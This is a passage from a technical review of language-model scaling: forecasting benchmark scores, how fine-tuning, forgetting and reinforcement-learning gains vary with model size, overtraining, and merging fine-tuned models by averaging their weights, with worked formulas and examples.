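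But Schaeffer's reply doesn't settle the practical question, because users often care about the kind of score that jumps. A program that is 95% correct, for example, may not run. Nor can we predict where a jump will come just from knowing that the loss improves smoothly, as the failed forecasts for GSM8K show. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes, as it did in Michaud's artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Some jumps may therefore be effects of scoring and others real, and we can't tell which are which from a smooth loss curve.

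### Making the test easier

van Adrichem and colleagues developed a method for forecasting scores when the small models are near zero. They give the models a variable amount of help, H, and measure how accuracy changes with both H and compute. They tried three kinds of help:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides some of the words at random.
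- Logit mixing adds the scores that a stronger "teacher" model gives each possible next token, multiplied by H, to the model's own scores.

In the first two, the solution doesn't state the final answer, so the model can't simply copy it. They then fit a single law to all the results:

accuracy = max(f, l + (u − l) × σ(b₁ log₁₀ C + b₂H + b₃))

Here σ is the sigmoid, l and u are its lower and upper limits, and f is a minimum score that even very weak models reach. Help and compute appear in the same sum, so one unit of H has the same effect as multiplying the compute by 10^(b₂/b₁). The small models' results with help are therefore evidence of how larger models would do without it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

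For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt. The researchers predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points using only runs of up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of that model's compute. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and using runs of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

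They repeated the forecast with nine sets of small runs. The average error was 3.3 points when they averaged over several runs at each budget that differed only in random seed, and 10.2 points with a single run at each budget. Chance differences between runs can therefore make a forecast of test scores much less accurate, even if the recipe and the formula stay the same.

Masking and truncation need no teacher, but they are less accurate for long extrapolations. On Delphi, one gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high, so the researchers averaged them. Across all the model families and benchmarks they evaluated, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, the ordinary sigmoid used the two smallest models to predict a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The average of masking and truncation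 was off by 3 points.

Partial solutions reveal differences between models because a more capable model makes better use of them. As a control, the researchers instead gave the model the correct answer with probability H. Every model that scores zero without help then scores exactly H, whatever its size, so the results don't show which model is closer to solving the problems.

These results call for caution because the researchers made their forecasts after the large models' scores were known, whereas Marin registered its forecast of the loss in advance. Their main comparison also leaves out families whose models all scored above zero without help, where the ordinary method has more information to use. The method also needs correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for problems that no existing model or readily available expert can solve.

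Forecasts are easier when the small models already do reasonably well. Li and Liu predicted DataDecide scores on ten common benchmarks, again using models of up to 530 million parameters to forecast those with 750 million and a billion. The error in the average score was 1.6 percentage points. For single benchmarks it ranged from 0.5 points on MMLU to 5.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The forecasts for the billion-parameter models were 2.4 points too low on average, even though these were only about twice as large as the largest models used to make the forecasts.

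## Do larger models gain more from fine-tuning?

The claim that larger models gain more from fine-tuning can mean that they end at a lower loss, that their loss falls further, or that they need less data to reach a given loss. Suppose fine-tuning on legal text takes a small model from a loss of 2.0 to 1.4 and a large one from 1.5 to 1.1. The large model ends lower, and it probably needs less legal text to reach 1.4 because it starts only 0.1 higher. But its loss falls by 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the small model. Most of the evidence concerns the final loss and the amount of data needed, and much less of it shows whether the loss falls further in larger models.

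### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured what pretraining is worth in units of fine-tuning data. They trained transformers on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found

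D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, in characters, and N leaves out the embeddings. By this formula, if the fine-tuning data has a million characters, pretraining is worth about 100 million characters of Python to a model with 10 million parameters and about 250 million to one with 100 million parameters.

The formula applies when fine-tuning data is scarce, defined as at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. With so little data, models trained from scratch hardly improve as they get larger, so their loss depends almost entirely on the amount of data. Two fine-tuned models with the same D_T should therefore have about the same loss, even if their sizes differ. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data, which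 multiplies it by 2.3. This is evidence that larger models reach a lower loss after fine-tuning and need less data to reach a given loss. It doesn't show that they improve more, because D_T compares a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch, not with its own base model.

The amount of fine-tuning data that has the same effect as a larger model depends heavily on the pretraining data. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the size exponent was still 0.38, but the data exponent fell to 0.096. A tenfold increase in model size would then raise D_T as much as a roughly 9,000-fold increase in Python data. This figure is so large mostly because extra Python adds little to D_T after pretraining on similar languages. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as the target, and mostly used settings tuned for training on text from scratch.

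*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning on several domains at once. For each domain, the method estimates how much the data from the other domains is worth, then puts the total into a power law with a floor. This law includes the effect of model size in a constant, so it can't show how the benefit varies with size.

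### A joint law for size and fine-tuning data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise text. They fitted

L = E + A/(N^α × D_f^β)

where D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples. The Chinchilla law adds a size term and a data term, whereas this law multiplies them. For English–German translation, its average error in predicting held-out results for different model sizes was 0.0048, compared with 0.0079 for an additive law.

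One study compared full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small addition to it. LoRA replaces an m × n weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and r is called the rank. A rank of 4 added only 0.19% to the parameters of the smallest model.

The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents. It gives the factor by which the number of examples would have to grow to lower the loss as much as doubling the model's size does.

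| Task | Method | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data worth a doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times |
| English–German translation | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 times |
| English–Chinese translation | full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times |
| English–Chinese translation | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400 times |
| Summarisation | full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times |
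| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 times |

The figure of 5,400 shows only that LoRA barely benefited from extra data on that task, and is not a realistic exchange rate. Full fine-tuning made better use of large datasets, but LoRA or a similar method was the better choice with only a few thousand examples. The difference between the methods shrank as the base model got larger.

The law also shows why the three meanings of "gain more" must be distinguished. For English–German translation with a million examples, it gives a loss of about 1.07 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Four times as many examples would lower these losses by 0.06 and 0.02, respectively. The larger model ends with a lower loss and needs fewer examples to reach any given loss, but it gains less from each additional example. Under the law, the same proportional increase in data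 removes the same percentage of the reducible loss at every model size, and larger models have less reducible loss left.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the size exponents from only four model sizes, because they held back the largest model to test the law. The law predicted that model's results poorly for LoRA on English–Chinese translation, which they attribute partly to unstable pretraining. They also chose the learning rates on the smallest model and used them for all sizes, which may have disadvantaged the larger models.

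In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested the same law on smaller models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They used 12 kinds of text and fine-tuned on between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. The law fitted with an average error of 0.9%, compared with 1.4% for an additive version, but the exponents varied greatly between domains. A larger model was a poor substitute for more fine-tuning data when the new text was unfamiliar. On a set of mathematics questions very unlike the pretraining text, a tenfold increase in model size cut the reducible loss by 13%, while ten times as much fine-tuning data cut it by 35%. On Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, the reductions were 26% and 5%.

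In these laws, "data" means the number of distinct examples, not how often a model sees each one. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the two separately when fine-tuning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on worked reasoning. With a fixed number of updates, many passes over a few examples gave better scores on mathematics and science tests than fewer passes over more examples. Comparisons of how much data two models need should therefore also state how long each one trains.

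### Experts in nine domains

Wang and colleagues trained their experts from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine experts for each size covered five fields of mathematics, three sciences and computer code. The training data were problems with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 93,700 problems for mathematics as a whole, 20,000 for each science and 82,000 for code. Every expert trained for two passes over its data with the same learning rate.

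The experts' loss generally fell with larger base models and longer training. Averaged across all nine domains, including those outside its own, a single expert's loss was about 0.82 nats per token with the smallest base model and 0.49 with the 32-billion-parameter one. But the larger base models probably had lower losses on these domains before fine-tuning too, so the curves don't show that they improved more.

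The loss differed greatly between domains. The biology experts had a much higher loss than the geometry experts, although both had similar numbers of training problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base models contained less knowledge of biology. The biology solutions may instead be less predictable, in which case the higher loss does not show that the biology experts learned less.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tests whether such losses can be forecast for larger models. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues to train on more selective data. The midtraining project uses a method similar to Marin's pretraining forecast to predict the loss on held-out mathematics:

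L(C) = E + A/(C/10¹⁸)^α

Here C is the compute used to train the base model before midtraining. The project fits a separate curve for each data mixture and learning rate, using small base models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and checks it against models trained with 10²¹ and 10²² operations. The predictions get worse if the fit leaves out the largest of the small models, and a power law without a floor predicts losses that are too low at very large compute budgets. The law describes the final loss, and it can't separate the effect of model size because C also depends on the amount of pretraining text.

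### Small changes to a large model

One explanation for why larger models need less data is that fine-tuning only has to make a simple change to them. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training only d numbers instead of all the parameters:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of the base model's parameters, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads their effect over the whole model. They defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest d that achieves 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with a few hundred million parameters, 200 numbers were enough for a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The intrinsic dimension fell during pretraining, and larger models tended to have a lower one.

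If a larger model needs fewer numbers to adapt, a smaller dataset may be enough to determine them. The results of Zhang and colleagues partly support this. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 128 hardly changed the loss, with fitted exponents between −0.002 and 0.004. But full fine-tuning still made better use of large datasets, so a simple change may achieve most of the improvement but not all. Aghajanyan's evidence came from classification tasks and from existing models that differed in more than size, so it doesn't show that size alone lowers the intrinsic dimension.

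### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it learned in pretraining. Bethune and colleagues measured this as the increase in loss on the original kind of text:

increase = E + A × D_ft^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α

Here D_ft is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. A larger fine-tuning set causes more forgetting because the model trains longer before it starts to overfit. The size exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81 across the 12 domains.

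For scientific papers and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the fitted law gives an increase in pretraining loss of 0.68 nats for a 41-million-parameter model and 0.11 for a 1.27-billion-parameter one. If 1% of the training mixture is pretraining text, the increases fall to 0.22 and 0.07. About 0.06 of each figure is the constant E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to the learning rate being higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining, which undid some of the benefit of the final decay. They suggest that a small model has to give up old abilities to make room for new ones, while a large one has capacity for both.

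The lower learning rate used for the two largest models is probably not the main reason that they forgot less, though it might explain part of the difference between sizes. They were fine-tuned at less than a third of the rate used for the three smaller models, but a law fitted only to those three predicted the two larger models' losses after fine-tuning to within about 0.8%.

Results for particular abilities are less clear. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families into small, medium and large, and measured what they lost in further training. It found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. Differences between model families and training methods could have hidden an effect of size. Even so, a larger model that forgets less, as measured by average loss, doesn't necessarily keep every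 ability better.

### When more pretraining does harm

A lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues found that models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first, if they had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from. The researchers called this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights, but they did not check whether better training settings would prevent it.

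Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar problem in a much larger model. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, and performed about as well overall as the version trained on only 1.5 trillion. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each version, so a single badly chosen rate doesn't explain the result.

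The harm depended on the task. After fine-tuning to answer questions about images, models with more pretraining still performed better on images, but some of their language abilities declined more.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. The loss after adding noise fell at first, because the base model improved faster than the damage grew, and then rose once the damage grew faster. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate reduced the damage, but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

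Their theory explains this with a very simple network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the squared error by s². If noise with variance γ² is then added to the weights, the pattern also adds about 2dγ²s to the error, where d is the width of the network. Learning the pattern therefore does more harm than good when

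s < 2dγ²

Early in training, the patterns are strong enough to be worth learning despite the noise. Later patterns are weaker, and larger changes to the weights bring the turning point sooner. Real language models are not linear, so this illustrates a possible mechanism but can't predict when a particular model will reach the turning point.

This doesn't contradict Zhang's law, in which more pretraining always helps. Zhang and colleagues tested that part of the law on a billion-parameter model with at most 283 billion pretraining tokens, whereas OLMo-1B got worse only after about 2.5 trillion. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) also fits a law in which pretraining always helps, using a single model size. Its formula includes a "transfer gap", a limit on how much pretraining can help with a different kind of text, but can't describe pretraining that does harm.

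Size might protect against overtraining, but the evidence is weak. Springer and colleagues saw no harm in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 for OLMo-1B when the harm began. If the harm depends on this ratio, the larger models had not trained for long enough to show it. The question matters in practice because Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

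Later work links the problem to sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. For a small change δ to a well-trained model, the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the damage depends on both the size of the change and the sharpness. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimated sharpness at different points in the pretraining of five language models. Sharpness rose when the learning rate decayed, and the paper argues that this causes the harm. But in Springer's small-model experiments, the learning rate decayed to zero in every run and longer training still made models more fragile, so the decay alone probably doesn't fully explain the harm.

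*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tries to prevent the problem during pretraining. It reduced sharpness in models with 60 million parameters by raising the peak learning rate and by using an optimiser that favours weights where small changes do little harm. If this also works for large models, part of the damage comes from how developers pretrain them rather than from the amount of text.

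### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and is trained to make the successful ones more likely. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used this method to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their "test loss" is the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, not cross-entropy. They fitted

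log(error) = −k(N) × log X + c(N)

k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

where X is the amount of training compute or data. The slope k(N) is the most direct evidence here on whether larger models improve more. It increases with size, so the same percentage increase in training removes a larger share of a larger model's errors. But it levels off towards K, and the gains were already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model even did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute, because it could take more training steps.

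Part of the advantage probably comes from the training method. For each problem, the model generates a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The method compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one correct answer, while one that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance. A stronger base model therefore gets a useful signal from more problems.

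Whether larger models gain more also depends on how improvement is measured. If one model's error rate falls from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 40%, both gain 10 percentage points in accuracy. But the first has removed 11% of its errors and the second 20%, so the second has the steeper slope in Tan's law. The law shows that larger models remove a greater proportion of their errors, which doesn't mean they always gain more percentage points.

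Slopes estimated from the smaller Qwen2.5 models closely matched how the 72-billion-parameter model learned, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the formula sets no minimum error, so it implies that enough training would remove every error. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead fits curves that separate the highest performance a method can reach from how efficiently it gets there. Most of its experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether larger models can reach higher performance or just approach the same limit faster.

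The gains in Tan's experiments hardly carried over to other subjects. Models of all sizes improved on mathematics tests outside the training set, but only slightly on programming and science questions. The larger models got worse on logic puzzles.

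## How can models be combined by averaging their weights?

A developer who wants one model for several domains can fine-tune a base model on all the data, or merge one expert model per domain by averaging the experts' weights. It is not obvious that averaging should work, because a network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, and the average of two networks trained separately from scratch is usually useless.

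### Why averaging usually fails

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail mainly because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero (the ReLU function). With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and the network still computes x. But averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

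The n hidden units in a layer have n! equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) describes this freedom to permute units as a primary obstacle to averaging networks trained from different starting points.

To test whether two models can be averaged, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights, θ(λ) = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a straight-line interpolation of the two models' own losses:

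barrier = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

Two models with similar losses and a barrier of about zero are linearly mode connected. The plain average is the point λ = ½.

Two networks can start from the same random weights and still average badly. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random weights, changing only the order of the examples and the random alterations to the images. For all but the smallest network, weighted averages of the pair did no better than random guessing at their worst. They then trained a single network for part of the run before copying it and training the copies separately. With ResNet-20, a small image network, the error barely rose between copies made after 3% of training. The larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. In the two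 small networks they checked, the result was the same when the copies trained for the full original length, so it was not just due to the copies having less time to drift apart.

### Why a shared base helps

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of its training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained image network several times on new kinds of pictures, such as chest X-rays and sketches. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between networks trained on the new pictures from scratch, even when those networks started from the same random weights. This is probably because pretraining has already given each hidden unit a role and fine-tuning mostly adjusts these roles, so units in the same position still match.

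The fine-tuned copies were also closer together, but distance alone does not explain the result. On chest X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only 28% farther apart than the fine-tuned ones.

Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned models can be averaged well either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the same data. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. Some pairs still had large barriers between them. The models formed clusters, and the large barriers appeared only between models in different clusters.

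The clusters had learned different strategies. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models in one cluster relied on shared words, so they would tend to accept that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat". Models in the other relied more on sentence structure. The researchers identified these strategies with specially written test sentences, though the clusters' scores on ordinary ones differed too. Further training didn't reliably bring the clusters together, since models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it. These were small classifiers, and it is unclear how often large generative models split this way.

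### Aligning models that share no base

Reordering units should help if mismatched units are the problem, but it is not enough in transformers, because their weights can also change in other ways without affecting the output. The attention heads, parallel parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, can go in any order. Within a head, one can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and undo this in the key weights. After slightly rewriting the normalisation layers, one can also rotate the whole internal coordinate system, as long as every layer uses the same rotation.

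Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used several of these symmetries to align two small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. Interpolating their weights without alignment gave a barrier of 4.35 nats. Choosing the transformations that made the weights most similar lowered it to 1.57. Then adjusting those transformations by gradient descent, to reduce the loss of the interpolated models, lowered it to 0.41.

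*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, June 2026) extended this to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Li and Shen transform both models instead of only one. This adds no new possibilities in principle, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single one, but it makes the search easier. The table gives the barriers on WikiText, in nats per token.

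| Pair of models | Plain interpolation | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Llama-type, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Most of the barrier therefore came from mismatched coordinates, not incompatible knowledge. Model size doesn't seem to determine how much of the barrier remains, since the models in the largest Pythia pair and the OLMo pair are about the same size.

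The remaining barriers are probably somewhat understated, because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText's training text and tested it on other text from the same collection. A mixture of 90% one 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 10% the other had a loss about 0.3 nats lower than either original. The transformations leave each original's output unchanged, so this gain suggests that the alignment also adapted the mixtures to WikiText. On other tests the mixtures did much worse than the originals. At a billion parameters, the originals answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly, and the aligned mixture answered 64%. For now, starting from a shared base is still the practical way to get models that can be averaged.

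### Four merging rules

With a shared base, it is convenient to work with task vectors. An expert's task vector is its weights minus the base model's, v = θ_expert − θ₀. All four common rules combine the task vectors of k experts into one update and add it to the base:

- Plain averaging adds the mean, (v₁ + … + v_k)/k. This is the same as averaging the experts' weights.
- Task arithmetic adds λ(v₁ + … + v_k), where the developer chooses λ. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.8/k, which makes the update 80% of the mean.
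- TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smallest entries to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign with the larger total and averages only the remaining entries that have this sign.
- DARE sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, then averages the results. The division keeps the expected value of each entry the same.

Take two experts and a model with only four weights, with v₁ = (6, 4, −1, 0) and v₂ = (4, −8, 1, 2).

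| Rule | Update | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (5, −2, 0, 1) | mean of each entry |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | (4, −1.6, 0, 0.8) | 80% of the mean |
| TIES, keeping the largest half | (5, −8, 0, 0) | trimming leaves (6, 4, 0, 0) and (4, −8, 0, 0); the second weight takes the sign of −8 |
| DARE, p = 0.5, one random draw | (4, 4, −1, 2) | dropping and doubling gives (0, 8, −2, 0) and (8, 0, 0, 4) |

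The two experts change the second weight in opposite directions. Averaging gives a value between the two changes, whereas TIES uses the larger change. In this draw, DARE happens to drop the −8, so the weight moves in the opposite direction to the average. Over many draws, DARE's mean update would be the plain average.

Crisostomi gives a reason why adding task vectors can work. If each expert takes a single gradient step computed on all of its data, its task vector is the negative gradient of its own loss, multiplied by the learning rate. The sum of the task vectors is then exactly one step of multitask training on the sum of the losses. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each expert's later gradients depend on the weights its own earlier steps produced, so the sum of the task vectors only approximates multitask training.

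### Why the loss falls as 1/k

Suppose we merge k experts chosen at random. Wang and colleagues derive how the expected loss depends on k, for a base model of fixed size. They treat the task vectors as independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the experts differ in each direction. Each expert gets the same weight, c/k, where c is 1 for plain averaging. The merged model is then

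θ = θ₀ + cμ + ε

Here ε is c times the random difference between the average of these k task vectors and the average of all possible ones. It has mean zero and covariance c²Σ/k, because averaging k independent draws divides the covariance of a single draw by k.

If ε is small and the loss is smooth, the loss is close to its second-order expansion around θ₀ + cμ:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + aᵀε + ½εᵀHε

where a is the gradient at that point and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the curvature. On average the linear term vanishes, because ε is as likely to help as to hurt. The quadratic term does not, and its average is half the trace of H times the covariance of ε. (The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.) So

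E[L] ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + A/k, with A = ½c² tr(HΣ)

The first term is a floor set by the mean update, and the second is the merging tail. The trace sums the loss's curvature times the experts' disagreement over all directions, so disagreement in flat directions adds nothing to it. The second expert removes half of the original tail and the third removes another sixth of it, so most of the gain comes from the first few experts.

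The proof assumes equal weights, small updates and a smooth loss. More precisely, the curvature must not change too abruptly, and very large task vectors must be rare enough. The neglected terms then shrink as k^(−3/2), faster than the tail. For averaging to lower the loss, the curvature must also be positive on balance in the directions where the experts differ.

Wang and colleagues also write the floor in terms of the base model:

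floor ≈ L(θ₀) + c gᵀμ + ½c² μᵀHμ

with the gradient g and the curvature now measured at the base. The mean update lowers the loss if it points downhill, but can overshoot. Combined with the tail, this gives a best scale of

c = −gᵀμ / (μᵀHμ + tr(HΣ)/k)

which is smaller when there are few experts, because a large step then also magnifies their disagreement.

This version needs a stronger assumption, that the whole mean update is small and not just the differences between experts. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) added a fifth of one image model's task vector to another fine-tuned model and tried to predict the change in its outputs from derivatives. Derivatives measured at the fine-tuned model predicted the direction of the change well, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), while those measured at the base gave only 0.12. Most of the difference arose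 within the first few dozen steps of fine-tuning. In small tests on language models, derivatives measured at the base did somewhat better than they had on image models, but still worse than those measured at the fine-tuned model. So even if the 1/k tail is right, quantities measured at the base may predict the floor poorly.

The derivation applies to plain averaging and to task arithmetic with λ = c/k. It also covers DARE if μ and Σ describe the task vectors after dropping and rescaling. Dropping entries with probability p and rescaling the rest keeps the mean the same but increases the variance of each entry by p/(1 − p) times its mean square. In the second-order approximation, DARE therefore has the same floor as averaging and a larger tail, so any advantage must come from effects the approximation omits. The size of the penalty in Wang's experiments is uncertain, because the paper gives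 DARE's setting both as a drop probability of 0.2 and as a density of 0.2, which would normally mean dropping 80%. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second.

TIES fits the theorem less well. It changes each expert's task vector according to the signs of the others, so the processed task vectors are not independent. It also divides by the number of experts that agree on the sign instead of by k. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these steps don't follow from their theorem.

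### When the experts come from a fixed pool

Wang and colleagues drew subsets from a pool of nine experts, but their proof uses the covariance for independent draws. Draws from a fixed pool of M experts aren't independent, because the same expert can't be chosen twice, and this changes the result.

Let S be the covariance of the task vectors in the pool, calculated with the usual divisor of M − 1. A single random pick has covariance S(M − 1)/M. Two different picks are slightly negatively related, with covariance −S/M, because the deviations from the pool's mean add up to zero. The average of k picks therefore has covariance

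(1/k) × [S(M − 1)/M − (k − 1)S/M] = S × (1/k − 1/M)

This is zero when k = M, as it must be, since there is only one way to choose the whole pool. Putting it into the same expansion, now around the pool's mean, gives

E[L] ≈ L_M + A(1/k − 1/M) = (L_M − A/M) + A/k

where L_M is the loss after merging all M experts and A is ½c² tr(HS). The curve still has the 1/k shape, so a good fit cannot distinguish a fixed pool from independent draws. But its constant is lower than L_M by A/M.

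For example, if M = 9, L_M = 0.50 and A = 0.36, the expected loss is 0.82 with one expert, 0.64 with two, 0.58 with three, 0.52 with six and 0.50 with all nine. A fitted curve would be 0.46 + 0.36/k, but the expected loss for merges from this pool never falls below 0.50. The fitted floor of 0.46 estimates the loss that infinitely many similar experts would achieve. It would be a fair estimate if the nine were a random sample from some larger population, but researchers picked these domains by hand, and five of them are branches of mathematics.

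The fixed pool also affects how much the loss varies between subsets. If experts were drawn independently, the standard deviation would normally fall as 1/√k, where k is the number of experts, so with eight experts it would be 35% of its value with one. But any two sets of eight from a pool of nine share at least seven experts. Leaving out one expert moves the average by only an eighth of that expert's distance from the pool's mean, so to first order the spread falls to 12.5% of its value with one expert. For the 32-billion-parameter model with DARE, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst subsets fell from about 0.086 to 0.015, or to 17% of its initial size. Much of this stability probably comes from the overlap between subsets and would not carry over to experts from outside the pool.

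### Interference

The tail is the part of the loss that adding experts can reduce. Merging also causes loss that more experts can't reduce, because the best weights differ between domains. Suppose there are two domains and a single weight x, with losses (x + 1)² and (x − 1)². The experts, at x = −1 and x = 1, each have a loss of 0 on their own domain and 4 on the other, for an average of 2. The merged model, at x = 0, has a loss of 1 on both. This halves the average loss, but each domain has a higher loss than with its own expert.

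The same halving holds for any number of experts if every domain's loss is quadratic with the same curvature and each expert is at its own minimum. A random expert's loss, averaged over all domains, is then higher than the average loss of the specialists on their own domains. Merging the whole pool removes half of this excess, and the other half remains in the floor as interference.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, gives a more general formula. If the merged model is θ₀ + Σλⱼvⱼ, its displacement from expert i is

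dᵢ = (λᵢ − 1)vᵢ + Σ λⱼvⱼ, summed over the other experts j

and for a quadratic loss the damage on task i is exactly ½dᵢᵀHᵢdᵢ, where Hᵢ is the curvature of that task's loss. The first part of dᵢ is shrinkage. In a plain average of nine experts, each keeps only a ninth of its own update. The second part is the push from the others, which can make up for the shrinkage or add to the damage. Task arithmetic with a larger λ reduces the shrinkage but strengthens the push.

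According to the formula, adding another expert's task vector interferes with a task if it changes weights to which that task is sensitive. Task vectors at right angles to each other can therefore still interfere, contrary to a common assumption. Suppose task 1's loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, and v₁ = (1, 0). Adding v₂ = (0, 1) in full raises task 1's loss by 5, although the vectors are at right angles. Adding v₂ = (1, 0), which is identical to v₁, raises it by only 0.05.

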